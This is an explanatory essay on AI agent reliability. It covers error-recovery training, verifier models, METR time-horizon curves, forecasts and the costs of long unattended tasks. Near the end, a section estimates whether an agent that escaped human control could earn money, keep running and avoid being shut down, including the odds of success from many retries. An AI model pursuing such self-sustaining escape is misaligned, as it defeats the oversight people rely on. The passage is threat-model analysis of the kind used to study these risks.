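Developers can train agents to recover more often, although the gains so far are modest. Li and Cai's method restores the environment to a point after an error and gives the agent a hint written by a stronger model. The agent then continues, and training rewards it if the new ending is better than the original. The hint is left out of the text the model trains on, so the model has to learn to recover without it. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 39.6% to 45.4%, but some of the gain came from making fewer errors. The rate at which the model corrected wrong steps was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with a standard training method.

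Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 runs in which an agent had made a mistake, carried on for a while and eventually recovered. The trained model noticed errors in 35.2% of its test runs, up from 19.9%. Its success rate on tasks from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%. A similar amount of training on successful runs of the same tasks raised it only to 13.8%, which suggests that the examples of recovery taught the model something that the successful runs didn't. However, it completed the task from at most 4.7% of the states in failed runs by its earlier version.

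Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and uses a separate model to judge its work. This is difficult even for large models. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The best models came within three steps of the mistake about half the time.

The team then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout labels each step in a run correct or wrong. Most steps are correct, so a model that approved everything would get most labels right while finding no mistakes. To prevent this, the team multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps during training, so a model that always approved or always objected would score zero. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes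 more accurately than the large models, including in the biological tasks, which it had not seen in training.

Scout can also choose among several attempts at a task. Unlike voting, this doesn't require any two attempts to match. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts per task, the attempt Scout rated highest succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task, the success rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. On BixBench, with 16 attempts per task, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

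The Terminal-Bench gain is seven or eight of the 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from command-line work, which may explain why it helped most there. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing attempts with Scout scored only 1.2 points above the best single-attempt score in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash's 76.8%. Neither gain shows that agents recovered from more mistakes, because Scout picked attempts that had already gone well. It can't help with a task on which every attempt fails.

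Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier during a run, so that the agent can stop and go back as soon as it makes a mistake. Bang and colleagues' results give this some support. They took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, used a language model to find where each run went wrong, and let the agent resume from just before that point. With the same number of retries, this solved more tasks than starting again from the beginning. The advantage was largest when the agent had few retries.

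Going back would not always be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been sufficient in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Going back and choosing between attempts also require that the abandoned work has no lasting effects. Developers can run five attempts at a coding task in separate copies of the software and discard four, but five attempts to pay an invoice could result in five payments.

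## What the competing curves predict for long tasks and AI forecasts

Forecasts about month-long tasks rely on curves that METR fitted mostly to tasks of a day or less. The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves nearly agree around an agent's 50% horizon, so the choice between them matters most for very short tasks, where people want near-perfect reliability, and for very long ones.

### One agent and three curves

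Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The table uses a k of 0.6 for the Weibull curve and METR's average slope for the log-logistic. A 160-hour task is about a month's work for one person.

| | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% horizon | 83 seconds | 1 second | 20 seconds |
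| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 50% horizon | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

Ord reports an even larger gap at 99% success, where the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. That ratio would put the log-logistic horizon at about 16 minutes here, which requires a steeper curve than METR's average. On the steeper curve, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.2 instead of 1.8, and success on the 160-hour task drops from 12% to 7%. This modest change in slope more than triples the 99% horizon.

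These differences matter to anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's work. An office that gives this agent 100 ten-minute tasks a day should expect about 0.7 failures a day under the exponential, 1.9 under the log-logistic with the average slope, and 4.4 under the Weibull.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, making them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result. If 1% of tasks had faulty scoring that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. Hamilton (2026) estimates that telling the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

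The 5, 14 and 16-minute figures also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts little about how hard a task is for AI. A slightly better agent's 99% horizon could therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30.

### How fast the horizon grows

A curve fitted to one agent doesn't predict how its successor will perform. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's recent time horizon measurements as about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

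The growth rate depends on the success rate one picks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold between them, while the 80% horizon grew only from 49 to 70 minutes. Extrapolating from these two models gives a doubling time of two months at 50% success and five months at 80%. Both estimates are very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

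Longer series give steadier estimates, such as METR's doubling times of seven months since 2019 and three and a half months more recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, agrees with the faster figure but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of computing budgets. Developers could expand this training quickly while its share was small, but they can't keep doing so once it is large.

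If all of an agent's horizons lengthen at the same pace, the 99% horizon eventually reaches any length the 50% horizon has reached. Forethought estimates that the 99% horizon lags by about four years under the exponential with a seven-month doubling time. The table extends the calculation to the other curves and to a four-month doubling time. The last column shows how long it takes to add another nine of reliability at the same task length, for example to go from 99% to 99.9%.

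| Curve | Doublings between the 50% and 99% horizons | Delay, 4-month doubling | Delay, 7-month doubling | Time per further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years | 13–23 months |
| Log-logistic, average slope | 7.7 | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 15–27 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 10.2 | 3.4 years | 5.9 years | 22–39 months |

The calculation assumes that better models stretch the curve without changing its shape. Hamilton found no correlation between k and model size, which supports the assumption, though he warns that his data are limited. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If k fell towards the human value of 0.37, the wait for 99% success would be even longer.

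### Reasons to expect slow adoption

The last column of the table resembles an argument by Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress in self-driving cars as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. All three curves also give equal time per nine, provided horizons keep doubling at a steady rate.

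In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, partly because organisations adopt it slowly where errors have serious consequences. An agent that usually succeeds can impress in a demonstration but still be unsuitable for a job that requires success nearly every time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark horizons themselves are too long, comparing them with records of agents' work inside AI companies. In those records, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. An estimate from benchmark scores is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

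Part of the gap arises because METR records how long tasks take outsiders, who work much more slowly than people who know a project. The rest may reflect how messy real work is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR has also added more open-ended tasks to its evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

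But Naam's low starting point doesn't necessarily mean slow growth. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a constant hazard rate would predict 21% success on the longer tasks in October, well below the actual 35%. Under the same assumption, both the Weibull and log-logistic curves through the October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from between 35 and 50 minutes in March. The horizon thus doubled every four or five months, not far from the recent pace on METR's benchmark.

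Naam claims that OpenAI's progress on the 80% horizon between June and October lagged far behind the forecasts. These figures can't settle the claim. From March to October, the 80% horizon tripled if one extends the Weibull curve down to short tasks, but rose by only about 30% if one extends the log-logistic curve.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. The figures would understate progress if staff began handing over harder tasks, or overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

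### Reasons to expect fast progress

The AI Futures Project used METR-style horizons in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. According to Naam, by late 2026 agents in its fast scenario could complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take people more than a year. The forecast was superexponential, meaning each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that an agent able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

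The three-state model of repair shows how that could happen and why it might be less useful than it sounds. In the earlier example with no permanent failures, about 89% of long runs end without an unrepaired error, whatever their length. The agent therefore has an infinite 80% horizon, but its 90% horizon is only eight steps.

Early data fell short of the superexponential forecast. In a discussion of GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), one commenter read the *AI 2027* curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, about two doublings short.

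Cautious forecasts have also missed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's task suite was nearly saturated.

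The main argument for faster growth today is that AI speeds up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

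If horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, the delay between the 50% and 99% horizons would shrink to about one year under the exponential and 1.7 years under the Weibull. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

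Some readers drew alarming conclusions from METR's assessment. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* (2026).

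Outsiders can't fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it.

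The two camps mostly care about different parts of the curve. A hospital or a bank needs agents that almost never fail, so it is waiting for a long 99% horizon. An AI laboratory can rerun a failed experiment and keep the run that worked, so a long 50% horizon, or even a 10% one, could speed up its research.

### The cost of a month of unattended work

Agents get more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer. A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. An agent that starts over whenever it fails needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is its success rate, and that number rises steeply with task length.

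The table applies this to the agent with a 16-hour horizon. It assumes that computing costs $17.60 per hour of human work the task represents (80 actions at $0.22 each). It also assumes that a person earning $150 an hour reviews every attempt, which takes a fifth of the time that doing the task by hand would take.

| Task | Person | Agent, exponential | Agent, Weibull | Agent, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
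| 8 hours | $1,200 | $540 | $600 | $590 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $10,800 | $6,300 | $6,100 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $7.8 million | $120,000 | $64,000 |

On one-day tasks, the agent costs about half as much as a person under every curve. On month-long tasks, it costs more than a person under every curve, but only the exponential makes the cost absurdly high. Cheaper computing alone wouldn't change these results much, because review accounts for 63% of the agent's cost in each case.

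OpenAI's usage gives a rough check on the assumed price. In October, its median researcher used about $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 for each hour it runs. An agent that works three times as fast as a person would then cost about $18 per hour of human work.

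Other assumptions are weaker. Review is nearly free when a test suite can reject a failed attempt, and a failed attempt may leave useful work behind. Both would make agents cheaper than the table suggests. Assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success makes agents look cheaper than they are, because an agent that always fails a task would keep spending money without ever completing it.

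The largest saving comes from dividing the work. If a person can split the month into 20 separate one-day tasks and review each one, the agent costs between $11,000 and $12,000, about half as much as a person. This works only if the reviews catch every error and the tasks really are separate. METR's long tasks are harder to split.

Splitting the work among agents without reviewing it could lower the chance of success if the hazard rate falls during a run. Under the Weibull curve, one agent has a 6% chance of completing the 160-hour task, while ten fresh agents doing 16 hours each have a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰), because each starts again at the risky early stage. But if k is below 1 only because METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks, a fresh agent faces no extra risk and splitting makes no difference. METR's data can't show which is true, so they don't establish that teams of agents are worse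 than one agent at long tasks.

### Could an agent pay for itself?

In some arguments about dangerous autonomous agents, these costs are a barrier. An agent that escaped human control would have to pay for its own computing, so it would need to earn money while making the same errors as any other agent.

Running costs don't look like much of a barrier. The agent in the table completes half of its 16-hour tasks, and each attempt costs about $280 in computing. A person would charge $2,400 for the same work. If clients paid the agent that price, but only for correct results, each attempt would bring in $1,200 on average, over four times what it costs.

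Setting up the business would be the harder part. The agent would have to find somewhere to run, open accounts, win clients and avoid being shut down. If this is a 160-hour task, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time under the exponential, 6% under the Weibull and 12% under the log-logistic. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1%, 48% and 72%.

Several of these assumptions make survival look too easy. Legitimate companies could run the same model and undercut the agent until its profits disappeared. Clients who kept receiving bad work would leave. METR's horizons also come from well-specified software tasks, and its tests found that agents do worse on messier ones. However, the agent may not need one unbroken month-long plan, since it could win clients one at a time and retry after each failure. It also may not need to earn anything if a person or government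 funds it. At the assumed price, running the agent at human speed all year would cost about $154,000.

The pace of improvement affects forecast dates more than the choice of curve does. If the time horizon starts at Opus 4.5's five hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, agents would have a 50% chance of completing a 160-hour software task in January 2029. If it starts at the 16 hours METR reported for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, they would reach that point in mid-2027. All three curves give the same dates because they agree at 50% success.

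### Many attempts at once

Someone with enough money can run many attempts in parallel instead of waiting for each to fail. If each succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a 90% chance of completing the 160-hour task, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would need about 2,400 attempts under the exponential (about $6.6 million in computing costs), 36 under the Weibull (about $100,000) and 18 under the log-logistic (about $50,000).

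Running agents in parallel is already common. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every good result and 5% of bad ones. Under the Weibull curve, the checker would accept on average 2.3 good results and 1.7 bad ones from the 36 attempts, so an accepted result would be right 57% of the time. Under the exponential, it would accept about 2.3 good results and 118 bad ones from 2,400 attempts, so an accepted result would be right about 2% of the time.

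The calculation for parallel attempts also assumes that one failure doesn't affect the other attempts. A laboratory can discard a failed training run, but a failed break-in may lead the target to repair the weakness, and a failed fraud may get the account closed. Suppose each attempt succeeds 6.25% of the time and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the effort. Even with unlimited retries, the overall chance of success is about 12%, compared with 48% for ten independent attempts.
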